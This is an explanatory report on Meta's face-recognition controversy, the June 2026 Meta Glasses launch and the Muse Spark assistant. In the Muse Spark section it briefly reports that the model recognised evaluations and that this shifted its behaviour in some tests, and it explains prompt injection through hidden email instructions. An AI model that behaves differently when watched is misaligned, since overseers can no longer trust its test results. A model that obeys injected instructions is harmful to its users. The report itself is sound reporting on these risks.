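Meta's defence is strongest if "feature" means something a customer can use. NameTag did not exist in that sense, and companies routinely put unfinished code in public apps and switch it on later, or never. But "nothing has shipped" is a misleading way to describe software already on tens of millions of phones. Stone could also easily have said at the start that Meta was testing face recognition and had not decided whether to release it, which was apparently true and which Meta said four days later.

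The assurance about a central database is narrower than it may sound, because a company can avoid building one and still send each wearer's phone the faceprints of their contacts. It would be useful to know whether Meta also rules that out.

### The Rank One licence

WIRED later found that the app had contained a second recognition system besides Meta's own, also dormant. It came from Rank One Computing (ROC), a Denver company that earns about 80% of its revenue from government customers. The Next Web's *Meta face recognition for its glasses came from a Pentagon contractor* reports that a licence issued to Meta allowed up to 10 million face templates. Biometric Update's *Meta licensed ROC facial recognition, liveness for smart glasses project* adds that the licence covered liveness detection, which checks whether a camera is seeing a real person rather than a photo or a mask.

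The evidence does not fully support The Next Web's headline. Buchodi traced NameTag's models to open-source designs, and the article itself places the Rank One software alongside Meta's system. Meta may have licensed the software to benchmark its own models or possibly to replace them. Meta declined to say why it bought the licence or whether the relationship continues.

Much of the coverage focused on Rank One's other customers, who include the US Marshals Service and Special Operations Command. The association is awkward for a consumer product, but a supplier's client list is weak evidence of what Meta intended, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Rank One or any agency would have received pictures from the glasses. The licence's capacity is more awkward. It allows ten million templates, two thousand times Facebook's limit on friends, which looks excessive for a feature that only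 recognises acquaintances. However, vendors often sell capacity in standard sizes, and the total might cover a large set of test faces. The licence sets only an upper limit, so it cannot show how many faces Meta planned to use.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested Rank One's software and found that one version produced false matches at sharply different rates depending on a person's sex and country of birth, with more errors for women.

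### The case for blind users

Bosworth made Meta's fullest case for the feature in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, which Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (2026) reported on 9 July. He said blind people's most common request to Meta is to be told who is in the room. According to Bosworth, they want this for people they know and have no interest in a worldwide database of faces. He said veterans with brain injuries had made a similar request because they struggle to remember who they are talking to and how they know them.

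The feature Bosworth described would identify only people the wearer had met in person with the glasses on. The wearer might say "okay, this is David, remember this person", and David's details would stay encrypted on the device. Bosworth also thought sighted people would use it for what Meta calls "the cocktail party problem", recognizing someone's face but forgetting their name.

Privacy campaigners tend to pass over a good argument for glasses that name colleagues, which is that they would give a blind wearer information that everyone else in the room already has. A sighted person who walks into a meeting can see which colleagues are present, and nobody regards this as surveillance. A blind person has to ask or wait for people to speak. OrCam's MyEye, a small camera that clips onto a blind person's glasses, already announces people whose faces the user has saved. Kaspersky's *Meta vs.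 privacy* quotes a statement from Meta that says, "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not."

The accessibility argument supports a particular design, to which Meta has not committed. It would hold just as well if the glasses did not use public Instagram accounts and deleted unknown faces immediately. It also doesn't explain why the feature should go to every buyer. Meta could restrict it to people who need it, although this would mean asking customers to prove a disability, which many would find humiliating. The 2025 plan to release the feature first at a conference for the blind may show sincere concern, or it may have been a way to give a controversial product a sympathetic introduction. The memo about distracted opponents makes the second reading hard to dismiss. In June, Meta did not respond when WIRED asked whether it was building NameTag for blind and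 low-vision users.

### Objections that apply even to the limited version

EFF pointed out in February that the glasses would have to take a faceprint of everyone who steps into view, even if the app stored only friends' faceprints, because it can't tell whether someone is a friend until it has encoded their face and compared it with the stored ones. Meta has no practical way to get consent from all these people, many of whom do not use its products.

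When the phone computes a stranger's faceprint and finds no match, the code that WIRED found puts the faceprint in a pending folder. The phone therefore accumulates a record of the people its owner has been near. Discarding unmatched faceprints within a second would do strangers very little harm.

Whether the law applies may also depend on where the faceprint is stored. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not collect or possess the face data that iPhone owners store on their own phones to unlock them. Meta could similarly argue that a NameTag database on the wearer's phone belongs to the wearer. But unlike iPhone owners, who choose to scan their own faces, passers-by have no choice, so that argument could well fail. Courts may consider related questions in a faceprint lawsuit that reached them in September.

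Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, objects to the technology more broadly. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), he and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued for a complete ban. In their view, people in public rely mostly on obscurity for protection. Anyone can see a stranger's face, but few people make the effort to find out who the stranger is, and face recognition removes that effort. They also doubt that limits will last, because each convenient use accustoms people to the technology and makes the next use easier to introduce.

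This is an argument against even the friends-only version of the glasses' face recognition. Once millions of frames can encode a face, Meta could extend the feature to public accounts by adding them to the database, without new hardware. Meta reportedly considered doing this, which makes the concern more credible. Still, the argument is not enough to justify a ban. Expansion is not inevitable, since Apple has put face recognition in phones since 2017 without turning it on passers-by, and a ban would also take MyEye away from the people who rely on it. The disagreement is about whether Meta would keep to a limit it sets for itself, and its record with photo tags is a reason to doubt that it would.

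Joseph Jerome, who used to work on policy at Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes the glasses, shares the doubt. "I don't know how Meta can responsibly deploy a technology like this," Jerome told WIRED, as quoted by Techopedia. The remark carries some weight because Jerome knows how the division makes such decisions.

### Whether the feature is coming back

Five weeks after Stone said that the feature did not exist, Bosworth confirmed in the July interview that Meta was exploring face recognition for the glasses. Social Media Today called the earlier denials "blatantly untrue" and concluded that the feature is probably coming in some form. "Blatantly untrue" is a little harsh, since Bosworth described something more limited than what critics feared, and Meta could explore the feature and still object to how WIRED had presented it. But Bosworth's account supports WIRED's central finding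 that Meta was developing face recognition for its glasses.

The interview is the latest known statement of Meta's position. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have released NameTag, restored its code to the app or promised to abandon it. Meta could restore the code with just an app update, and NameTag could then work with glasses people already own.

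## The launch of 23 June 2026

Meta announced Meta Glasses on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks after WIRED's report on the face-recognition code. The glasses went on sale the same day in 17 countries: the United States, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland. American buyers could order them from Meta, Best Buy or Amazon, or go to LensCrafters or Sunglass Hut.

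### Three frames and 26 styles

The three frames differ mainly in shape. The Adventurer is a slim rectangle and comes closest to the familiar Ray-Ban look. The Fury is a thick, oversized square. The Kylie edition, which Meta also calls Starfire, is a narrow oval designed to rest low on the nose.

| | Adventurer | Fury | Kylie edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | Standard and large | One | One |
| Colour and lens combinations at launch | 8 | 7 | 3 |
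| Weight | 53.8 g or 54.8 g | 59.9 g | 54.6 g |

Meta advertised 26 styles, which Quartz took to mean 26 combinations of colour and lens, but UploadVR listed only 18. The totals match if Meta counted each of the eight Adventurer combinations twice, once for each size (16 + 7 + 3 = 26). Buyers therefore probably have fewer than 26 different looks to choose from.

### Fit and prescriptions

Most of the physical changes concern fit. The nose pads click into three positions. The ends of the arms contain a wire, so the wearer can bend them for a firmer hold behind the ears. The hinges open wider than usual to suit broad faces. The standard Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2 has none of these features. The wide hinges came from the Ray-Ban Meta Optics Styles, a line Meta released in March 2026 for people who wear prescription glasses all day.

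In *Meta launches cheaper smart glasses without Ray-Ban*, Song found the adjustable pads helpful for a low nose bridge. Android Central's *Meta is helping your budget by launching three AI glasses at $299* also reports an immediate improvement from the pads, but hardly any from the bendable arms.

Meta Glasses accept prescription lenses with strengths from −12 to +2.25 dioptres, where minus numbers are for short sight and plus numbers are for long sight. Meta's website supplies lenses only down to −6, so anyone more short-sighted has to go to an optician. Buyers can also have an optician fit prescription lenses after purchase without losing the warranty.

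Sutrich (2026), in *Why Meta's new smart AI glasses might not be for everyone*, criticised the new line's prescription range as narrower than that of the Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2, which runs from −6 to +6. This is fair for long-sighted people, since someone who needs +4 cannot use the new frames at all. But Sutrich counted only the lenses that Meta sells online. Through an optician, very short-sighted people can use the new line with lenses stronger than −6, the limit Sutrich gives for the Gen 2.

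### Camera, battery and case

Meta kept the Gen 2's main camera specifications. The camera takes 12-megapixel photos, has a 100-degree field of view and records 3K video at 30 frames per second. Meta's *Compare AI glasses* lists six microphones for the new frames and five for the Gen 2 Wayfarer. The new glasses also have a second button on the right arm, the action button, which starts the assistant unless the wearer assigns it another function.

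Meta promises "over 8 hours" of battery life for the new glasses and "up to 8 hours" for the Ray-Ban Gen 2, so any improvement is small. The new charging case adds 40 hours, compared with 48 for the Ray-Ban case. Someone travelling without a power socket would therefore get about 48 hours in total from the new glasses and 56 from the Ray-Bans.

The case folds flat when empty and fits in a jacket pocket. Meta first used this design for the Ray-Ban Display. The older case stays the size of the glasses even when empty, which is a nuisance for anyone who wears the glasses all day and has to carry it.

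### Prices at launch

The price depends on the lenses as well as the frame. Polarised lenses, which cut glare from water and roads, cost about $30 extra. Transitions lenses, which are clear indoors and darken in sunlight, cost about $80 extra.

| Lenses | Adventurer | Fury | Kylie edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or ordinary tint | $299 | $299 | $399 |
| Polarised | About $330 | About $330 | Not among the launch styles |
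| Transitions | About $380 | About $380 | $479 |

The approximate prices come from UploadVR, which rounded them. *Meta’s New AI Glasses Are Designed (and Voiced Over) by Kylie Jenner* (Datskovska, 2026) gives the exact prices for the Kylie edition.

Some launch-day coverage priced all three frames at $299. Android Central used the figure in its headline and repeated it for the Kylie edition in the article. Kozuch (2026) applied it to the whole range in the title *I went hands-on with all of Meta’s new $299 smart glasses*. The mistake probably came from the wording of Meta's announcement, in which Meta described the line as "starting at just $299" and introduced the Jenner collection in the next sentence without a separate price. Sutrich gave the Kylie edition's correct price, $399, in a follow-up for Android Central on 9 July.

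### How much cheaper they are

Meta's $299 glasses cost $80 less than the $379 Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2, a saving of about a fifth, and have nearly identical hardware. The Next Web's *Meta’s $399 Kylie Jenner glasses will talk back in her voice* (2026) puts the difference from the Ray-Bans at roughly $100, but that is the gap with the Oakley HSTN, which starts at about $400. The $80 difference is between starting prices, and an Adventurer with Transitions lenses costs about as much as the most basic Gen 2.

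The new glasses have the same $299 list price that the Ray-Ban Meta Gen 1 has had since 2023. During launch week, the Gen 1 was on sale from $224, according to UploadVR, which made it Meta's cheapest pair of camera glasses. The extra $75 for the new model bought about twice the battery life and sharper video, which is reasonable for anyone who plans to wear the glasses for more than a few hours a day.

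In Britain, Meta's comparison page lists the Adventurer from £269 and the Ray-Ban Gen 2 Wayfarer from £379, a gap of £110, which is larger than the $80 gap in the United States. The Kylie edition starts at £359, £20 less than the Wayfarer, whereas in the United States it costs $20 more than the cheapest Gen 2. Meta evidently set prices market by market.

### The disagreement over the chip

Reporters disagreed about whether the new glasses have a better processor. Android Central reported that they use the upgraded chipset from the Meta Ray-Ban Display, and that Meta said this chipset makes conversations with the assistant smoother. UploadVR reported that they have the same chipset as the Gen 2. Song wrote that the internal specifications match those of the Ray-Ban Meta Optics Styles. Meta labels the Optics frames "Gen 2", so Song's account fits UploadVR's slightly better.

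On its product page for the *Starfire Kylie Edition*, Meta lists 2 gigabytes of working memory and 32 gigabytes of storage but does not say which chip the glasses use.

Smoother conversations are weak evidence of a new processor. Meta's servers do most of the processing needed to answer a question, and Meta launched the glasses with a new AI model, Muse Spark, which could explain the improvement by itself. Sutrich accepted that the chip was slightly better and later found some conversations marginally faster than on the older glasses, but he thought nobody would notice without "counting the milliseconds". It is still unclear which chip is inside, but a buyer has no practical reason to choose the new glasses for their processor.

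### Why Meta dropped the Ray-Ban name

Alex Himel, the head of Meta's wearables division, said the reason was price. He told Song that Meta wanted a cheaper pair and had considered EssilorLuxottica's less expensive brands, but that few people knew them and "there wasn’t an obvious fit". He gave Bloomberg a similar explanation, quoted by Quartz, describing the range as "Ray-Ban Meta here, Oakley Meta here and Meta at the bottom". Bosworth told CNN that reaching more people depended on price as well as design and style.

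The explanation is believable, since Meta cut the price and changed little else. But neither Meta nor EssilorLuxottica appears to have published what the Ray-Ban name costs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $80 comes from avoiding that cost and how much from Meta accepting a smaller profit. Himel's explanation also leaves out that selling glasses under its own logo lets Meta build a brand it owns instead of strengthening Ray-Ban, which belongs to its supplier.

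Song rejected the theory that EssilorLuxottica wanted to distance itself from Meta's privacy scandals. The eyewear company helped design the new frames, and its name is inside the arms, though in very small print. Meta continued to sell Ray-Ban and Oakley models alongside the new line, so The Next Web was wrong to say that Meta had "retired the Ray-Ban branding". Meta's *Shop accessories* page has since listed a charging case for a Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3.

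The price cut makes it harder to tell from the new line's sales alone how much the Ray-Ban name matters. If Meta Glasses sell well, buyers may be indifferent to the name, or they may like it but not enough to pay $80 more for it.

### What the Kylie edition adds

The two $299 frames cost $80 less than the version with a famous brand name. The Kylie Jenner edition costs $100 more than those frames but has the same camera and battery life. UploadVR described it as EssilorLuxottica's smallest frame yet for this hardware, with lenses only 32 millimetres high. It also noted a strong resemblance to glasses that Google and the fashion brand Gentle Monster had announced in May, but thought that both companies were probably following the same fashion.

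The most visible addition is a small gem in the upper corner of one lens, near the camera. The Next Web said it refers to the paparazzi flashes that follow Jenner. Quartz and The Next Web put the gem on the right lens, while Song and Datskovska put it on the left, probably because some described the glasses as seen from the front and others as seen by the wearer. Meta does not include the gem with prescription lenses, so a short-sighted buyer who wants it would need contact lenses.

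The other additions are more practical. The nose pads are metal, which makes it easier to wipe off make-up, and the charging case has a mirror inside. The glasses also play a custom chime when the wearer puts them on or takes them off.

The Kylie edition is the only model on which Meta AI can speak in Jenner's voice. The voice is optional and is used for everything from set-up instructions to battery level. Meta advertises it as "voiced by Kylie herself", while Quartz called it an AI-generated version. Both descriptions can be accurate. Datskovska reported that Jenner recorded some phrases, including "rise and shine", which she had already made famous. She could not record an answer to every possible question, so software has to generate the rest in an imitation of her voice. Meta previously offered the voices of the actors John Cena, Keegan-Michael Key and Awkwafina.

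### The deal and the buyers Meta wanted

Meta described the glasses as a collaboration with Jenner and as her first venture into wearable technology. Neither side appears to have disclosed what Meta paid her, whether she receives a share of sales or how much of the frame she designed herself. They also do not appear to have disclosed the terms covering her synthetic voice, including how long Meta may use it.

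The choice of Jenner indicates which customers Meta wanted, although its announcement did not name a target group. Datskovska wrote that Meta wanted to appeal to younger people who expect technology to be stylish. The Next Web pointed to Jenner's hundreds of millions of Instagram followers and her audience for beauty products, and contrasted these people with the early adopters and keen filmers who had bought most of the earlier glasses. The metal nose pads and the mirror suggest that Meta designed the product for this audience as well as advertising to it.

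Meta promoted the edition with three short films. According to Manifest Media's *Meta turns everyday moments into smart experiences through Kylie Jenner's eyes* (2026), the first shows Jenner, late for an event, taking a call from her mother through the glasses while she looks for something to wear. 404 Media's *I Have Thoughts About That Kylie Jenner Meta Glasses Ad* described another advertisement, shot mostly from Jenner's point of view, in which assistants and tradespeople lead her around her house before she drives off to spray-paint "XO, KYLIE" on a billboard of her own face. The writer found it creepy. Most of the people in it are at Jenner's home to work or make deliveries, so the advertisement largely avoids what worries critics of the glasses, which is that wearers will film strangers without their consent.

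Salon (2026) called the collaboration "reputation laundering" and argued that Meta was using Jenner to make constant visibility look desirable and privacy look overrated. The criticism has some merit, because Jenner chose to live on camera and is paid for it, unlike most people who appear in front of the glasses. But Meta would have had a commercial reason to hire a celebrity with her following even if its reputation had been spotless. The advertisements fit both motives, and nothing Meta has published shows which mattered more.

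### The overlap with Prime Day

The launch fell on the first day of Amazon's largest annual sale. Engadget's *Amazon Prime Day 2026 will run earlier this year* (2026) gave the sale's dates as 23 to 26 June, a couple of weeks earlier than in 2025. Amazon chose the week because of the football World Cup and the 250th anniversary of American independence, according to Fox Business' *Amazon announces dates for this year's Prime Day sales event* (2026).

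The launch fell on the same date as Amazon's Prime Day, which Meta did not mention in its announcement. Meta may have picked the date because Amazon sells the glasses and people would already be looking for electronics. It may equally have wanted to launch before the summer, when people buy sunglasses. The shared date is the only evidence of a link and is too weak to show that Meta planned one.

### What longer tests found

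Reporters at the launch demonstrations wore the glasses for a few minutes. Reviewers who wore them for hours over the following weeks disagreed most about comfort.

Pero (2026), in *Meta Fury AI Glasses Review*, wore the Fury on and off for about an hour at a time, found it as comfortable as the Ray-Bans, and called it "cheaper, but somehow better." Engadget's *Meta Glasses review* (2026) describes wearing the Fury for longer. A ridge along each arm pressed on the side of the reviewer's head after a few hours, and the frame left deep dents in the reviewer's nose. Sutrich felt the weight of the new glasses after only half an hour and recommended adding padding. Rokid's AI glasses, which Sutrich considered comparable, weigh 46 grams.

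Reviewers disagreed about comfort partly because they tested the glasses for different lengths of time, and probably also because their faces are shaped differently. Both detailed reviews of a single frame were of the Fury, which is about five grams heavier than the other frames, so someone who wants to wear the glasses all day should try the Adventurer before deciding that the whole line is uncomfortable.

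Engadget's reviewer got about four and a half hours from a charge while playing music fairly steadily, little more than half of what Meta promises. Meta's figure must be based on lighter use. Steady music is still a realistic test, because the reviewer often met owners who barely used the AI features. For them, the glasses are largely headphones with a camera.

Sutrich liked the new action button but found it too close to the capture button and too easy to confuse with it, so a wearer who wants the assistant could take a photo by mistake. Pero complained that the camera is smaller than before and harder for other people to spot. Himel told Song that Meta had already made the camera smaller in March, on the Optics Styles.

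Engadget gave the glasses 8 out of 10. It found them a little less polished than the Ray-Bans but good value, and recommended the more expensive Optics line for people who need prescription lenses. It also warned of the added cost of Conversation Focus, which makes the person in front of the wearer easier to hear in a noisy room. The feature is free for three hours a month. Further use requires a Meta One subscription at $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is three times what a buyer saves by choosing these glasses over Ray-Bans.

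## What Muse Spark does on the glasses

Meta advertised the new glasses as its first to launch with Muse Spark, the AI model behind the assistant. Meta had released the model on 8 April 2026. Meta Superintelligence Labs built it. Meta created this research unit in 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Muse Spark was the unit's first model and that Meta had spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment.

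### From a picture and a question to an answer

Muse Spark is multimodal, meaning it accepts pictures as well as text. Meta has published little about the model's internal structure, but multimodal models generally handle visual questions the same way.

Suppose the wearer looks at a shelf of medicines and asks, "Which of these is for hay fever?" Once the question and the picture reach Meta's servers, software there cuts the picture into small squares and converts each square, and each word or part of a word in the question, into a list of numbers. The model then calculates how strongly each piece bears on the others, which links "hay fever" to the squares showing an antihistamine's label. It generates the answer a word or part of a word at a time, based on the picture, the question and the answer so far.

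The last step helps explain why such assistants give wrong answers that sound confident. If the label is too blurred to read, the name of a common hay fever drug is still a likely next word, so the model may give it. Training can make a model more likely to respond that the text is unreadable, but this doesn't always work.

Muse Spark replaced Llama 4, which could also accept pictures. The main change is that Muse Spark can reason, meaning it generates intermediate steps before it answers. This takes time, during which a wearer waiting for a spoken answer hears nothing.

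Meta trained the model with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for long reasoning. For example, if a correct answer earned 1 point and each 1,000 words of reasoning deducted 0.1 (invented figures), a correct answer would score 0.9 after 1,000 words and 0.6 after 4,000, so training favours shorter reasoning. Meta reported that on some tests the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far less reasoning. Meta does not appear to have published how much reasoning the model does when it answers through the glasses.

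Meta let anyone download Llama 4's weights, the numbers that training produces, but it has not released Muse Spark's, as *Life After Llama* reported. To test how well Muse Spark interprets pictures, outside researchers have to use Meta's products or, since July, its service for developers.

### What Meta reported about the model

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) states that the company can now train a model to match its previous one, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing. That figure does not cover the computing needed for each answer. Meta also reported a score of 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the model achieved this in a special mode that runs several agents in parallel, which Meta was introducing on its website. The score is therefore of almost no use to a buyer judging the glasses.

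The work on health is more relevant. More than 1,000 doctors helped Meta prepare training data. In one demonstration, the model put green and red dots on a picture of food for a pescatarian with high cholesterol. Glasses without a display can't show dots, so the assistant would have to describe each dish aloud.

Muse Spark scored 52 on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 61, according to UploadVR. Meta admitted that the model was weaker at coding and long autonomous tasks, but these weaknesses matter little for uses such as asking about a menu.

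Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is mostly about catastrophic misuse. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it rated that risk as high. After adding refusals and monitoring, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark more often recognised that it was being tested than any other model it had examined. Meta then found evidence that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities, but this makes the model's good scores for honesty a little harder to trust.

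Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records two improvements that matter to wearers:

- **Confidence.** On very hard questions, the mismatch between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 50.3 to 23.4, where 0 would be perfect. This is useful on glasses, because a listener has little besides the assistant's own wording to judge an answer by.
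- **Hidden instructions.** In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. On one standard test, such attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against the original model and 0.7% against the update. Since May, wearers in the United States and Canada have been able to ask Meta AI to read their emails aloud, and an email is an obvious place to hide an instruction.

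### Which model the glasses run

Muse Spark reached the older Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses in May 2026. Android Central's *Meta's Muse Spark arrives on AI Glasses Gen 1* (2026) reported that both generations would get it, so even owners of the 2023 model did not need new glasses. The Meta Ray-Ban Display stayed on a version of Llama 4 until July. UploadVR had complained that Llama 4 "felt like an anchor" on the Display's AI features. It thought the update took longer because the AI on the Display has to produce pictures for the lens as well as speech.

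When Meta Glasses went on sale, Muse Spark was available on the older models only in the United States and Canada. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) then listed it in a general update for the week of 29 June without naming countries, so owners elsewhere may have received it that week.

As of early December 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 is the latest model Meta is known to use in Meta AI. Meta announced the update for the assistant as a whole, so the glasses presumably use it too.

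In September Meta launched Muse, a separate product from Muse Spark despite the similar name. Muse is an agent, meaning that it can take actions such as booking a flight as well as answer questions. *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent* (Heaney, 2026) explains that it uses the Muse Spark model and works on its own virtual computer in the cloud, with a web browser and files. Meta said that the agent would come to the glasses "soon". *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company was already testing an option to make it the default assistant. The agent does not appear to have reached the glasses by early December. When it does, prompt injection will become a more serious risk, because a hidden instruction can lead the agent to take actions.

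### Which features shipped

Meta announced several features with the glasses, but some of them were not ready on launch day.

| Feature | At the launch on 23 June 2026 | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Visual questions with Muse Spark | Working on Meta Glasses | Already on older models in the US and Canada |
| Live translation in 14 more languages | Announced and demonstrated | From the week of 29 June |
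| Dynamic photo | Promised for June | From the week of 29 June |
| Food logging | Demonstrated | Still in beta for some users in July |
| Walking directions | "Coming soon" | By early September, in the US, Puerto Rico, Canada and some cities elsewhere |

Each time the wearer presses the button, dynamic photo takes several frames and recommends the best one. The wearer can choose a different frame.

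Walking directions arrived after launch with the v28 update, which Bonggolto describes in *Ray-Ban Meta glasses update makes them more useful on the go*. Android Central's launch report gave the impression that the glasses already had them. The wearer says, for example, "Hey Meta, navigate to Times Square", and hears each turn through the speakers. If the destination is too far to walk, the glasses can send driving directions to the phone.

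The Kylie edition's voice is the only AI feature exclusive to the new line. Translation and dynamic photo also came to the Ray-Ban and Oakley models in the same update, so neither is a reason for owners of those models to buy Meta Glasses.

### How live translation works

During a translated conversation, the wearer hears the other person's words in the wearer's language through the speakers. The other person reads the wearer's replies on the phone, where the companion app shows both sides of the conversation.

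Meta's first translation languages were English, French, Italian and Spanish. TechSpot reported in 2025 that these could work offline if the user downloaded language packs beforehand. German and Portuguese followed. The 14 languages Meta added in June 2026 are Arabic, Dutch, Finnish, Greek, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Russian, Swedish, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese. Meta had already offered five of them to members of its early-access programme in March.

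All 14 languages need cloud processing, according to Android Central. Users don't have to download anything, but a traveller in Tokyo without mobile data can't use the Japanese translation. Cloud processing also sends the conversation off the phone, including the words of someone who may know nothing about the glasses.

Support for translating a language is also separate from support for giving the assistant commands in it. The June update let owners operate the glasses in Japanese and Korean, and v28 later added Mandarin.

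### The launch-day demonstrations

Reporters who tried the Mandarin translation in New York disagreed about its speed. The Verge's Song found it "pretty smooth", with a slight delay that Song blamed on the noise of other people talking. Android Central's reporter found the delay noticeably longer than in other languages. Meta said the delay occurs because the meaning of Chinese words often depends on context. Waiting for the rest of the sentence slows the translation but reduces the risk of choosing the wrong meaning.

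Engadget's *Meta Glasses hands-on* offers the best evidence of accuracy, because its reporter speaks both Mandarin and English and could check the translation. The reporter talked with a Meta product manager about Sichuan restaurants. The translation was accurate apart from a few small stumbles, and it still worked when the manager said "East Village" in English in the middle of a Mandarin sentence.

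Song also asked the assistant to estimate the calories in a plate of canapés. Its answer was a rough figure of 280, with a note of uncertainty about one made with prosciutto and fig. Nobody weighed the food or checked the recipe, so the accuracy of the estimate is unknown. A picture often doesn't show enough to determine the calories. For example, a tablespoon of olive oil that the camera couldn't see would have made the estimate about 120 calories too low.

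The assistant had mixed results with visual questions. It described the room correctly for Engadget's reporter and translated an Arabic sign about confectionery. But when asked to describe the reporter's outfit, it repeatedly mistook a large camera lens for a glasses case. When Song asked it to recommend a purple keychain charm, it suggested options such as grapes or a lavender doughnut. She found these generic but better than the recommendations she got a year earlier.

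These demonstrations prove very little about everyday use. Meta chose the room, supplied the phones, and used its own employees as conversation partners for translation. The reporters asked a handful of questions and did not measure an error rate. The failures are more informative than the successes because they happened even in conditions Meta had arranged.

Muse Spark may also not be responsible for every improvement. Meta told Song that she could now talk to the assistant more naturally. But wearers of some Ray-Ban and Oakley models in the United States and Canada had been able to interrupt it and ask follow-up questions without repeating "Hey Meta" since March, before Muse Spark was on any glasses.

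### What longer use found

Conversations were barely faster in Sutrich's tests, and Muse Spark's responses were still inconsistent in a Popular Mechanics test that Virtual Reality News cited in July 2026. Hector gives the most favourable account in *After three weeks wearing the Meta Ray-Ban Scriber Optics*, calling the three weeks mostly "a joy". But he was judging the whole product, including the speakers and camera, and people can love the glasses while rarely using the assistant. Bonggolto found this pattern among Reddit users, who mostly praised hands-free photos, calls and audio and often complained about Meta AI's limitations.

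Tech Edition's *Ray-Ban Meta AI glasses review*, based on five days with the Gen 2, similarly found the audio and camera strong and the AI unreliable. Like many reviews from 2026, it does not identify the model the assistant was using, which is a problem because a complaint about Llama 4 may no longer apply.

In TaxHeal's *I tested AI glasses in Paris. Here’s what they got wrong*, a traveller asked twice how tall the Eiffel Tower was and heard 330 metres the first time and 324 the second. The second answer was probably just out of date, because the tower grew from 324 to 330 metres in 2022, when engineers added an antenna. A person reading search results on a phone might notice the date on the page, but a wearer who hears only "324 metres" cannot.

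Food logging works better when the wearer helps. In Tom's Guide's *I stopped weighing my food*, a reporter cooking chilli told the glasses about the two tablespoons of olive oil and the pound of turkey going into the pan. The assistant retained this information when the reporter sat down to eat. This is a sensible way to account for hidden ingredients, but the wearer then does much of the logging. The trial involved only one person, so it doesn't show how accurate the logging is in general.

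Controlled research suggests one reason results vary so much: pictures from glasses tend to be harder to interpret than ordinary photos. The wearer doesn't frame or zoom the shot, and the object may be dark, blurred or partly hidden. Multimodal models from before Muse Spark correctly answered between 24% and 52% of a set of 2,520 questions about pictures with such problems. Meta's Lumos system scored higher, but only on questions about text. No comparable figure for Muse Spark on the glasses appears to have been published, so nobody outside Meta can say how often its visual answers are wrong.

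### Blind and low-vision wearers

Even an adequate description of a menu may be very useful to a wearer who can't read it without help, as sighted wearers usually can. Kelley wrote for the American Foundation for the Blind in autumn 2025 that being able to search a menu quickly "conjured up the notion of 'magic glasses.'"

Kelley also described the assistant recognising a lamp but failing to locate it reliably. When Kelley asked whether the room had a lamp, the assistant mentioned one on a bedside table. Its later answers put the lamp a few feet off and then a little to the left, although it was actually on the right. A similar mistake about a kerb or a staircase could be dangerous, and blind wearers, who benefit most from the assistant, are also less able to catch its errors.

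*My review of the Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses*, published on AppleVis, was less enthusiastic and called the AI the "big weak point". AppleVis is a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products. The glasses read signs and posters correctly, but the reviewer usually had to ask a second question to get the useful part. Asking "What does the sign say?" worked better than asking for a general description.

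Meta has addressed part of this complaint with detailed responses, an accessibility setting that produces fuller descriptions. It began introducing the setting in the United States and Canada in June 2025 and extended it to Live AI in February 2026. But fuller descriptions also give the model more opportunities to be wrong.

Wearers can also call a sighted volunteer through Be My Eyes, and on the new frames they can assign this to the action button. A volunteer can say that the picture is too dark or ask the wearer to turn left. Many people will prefer the assistant for routine questions because it is available immediately and doesn't require involving another person. Neither option is completely private for reading a personal letter, because a volunteer would see the letter, and Meta's reviewers may see it if the wearer uses the assistant, unless the owner has turned off storage.

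Kelley's account dates from before Muse Spark reached the glasses, and the AppleVis review probably does too. Consumer Reports also relied on one person's experience when it asked the recording artist Lachi, who is legally blind, to try the glasses as a navigation aid on tour. Lachi says in *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?* that this was not a formal product evaluation. These accounts are good evidence that some blind people find the glasses valuable, but they can't establish how safe it is to depend on the glasses. The glasses also don't tell blind wearers who is in the room, which is the request Meta used to defend face recognition.

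### Whether the assistant justifies a camera

Meta argues that glasses are "the ideal device" for an assistant that understands the world from the wearer's perspective. In *Meta’s Very Own Smart Glasses Go on Sale Today for $299*, Peter Bristol, Meta's head of industrial design, compared the glasses to public transport, saying, "People will use it when it's good enough." On this view, objections to the camera will fade as the assistant improves.

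Song doubted that Muse Spark, or any other current model, was useful enough to outweigh the public's privacy concerns. When Meta's head of wearables pointed out that early smartphones had also caused alarm, Song replied that smartphones had obvious uses that made the trade-off seem worthwhile, and that smart glasses did not yet have such uses.

Song's argument is stronger for sighted wearers than for blind ones. A sighted person can take out a phone, point it at a menu and ask the same question, so the glasses save a few seconds and keep the hands free. That helps a cook or someone carrying a child, but it is a modest advantage for most people. Bristol's comparison also leaves out bystanders. Passengers who find a bus good enough put up with its drawbacks themselves, but many of the drawbacks of a face-worn camera fall on people who get nothing from the assistant.

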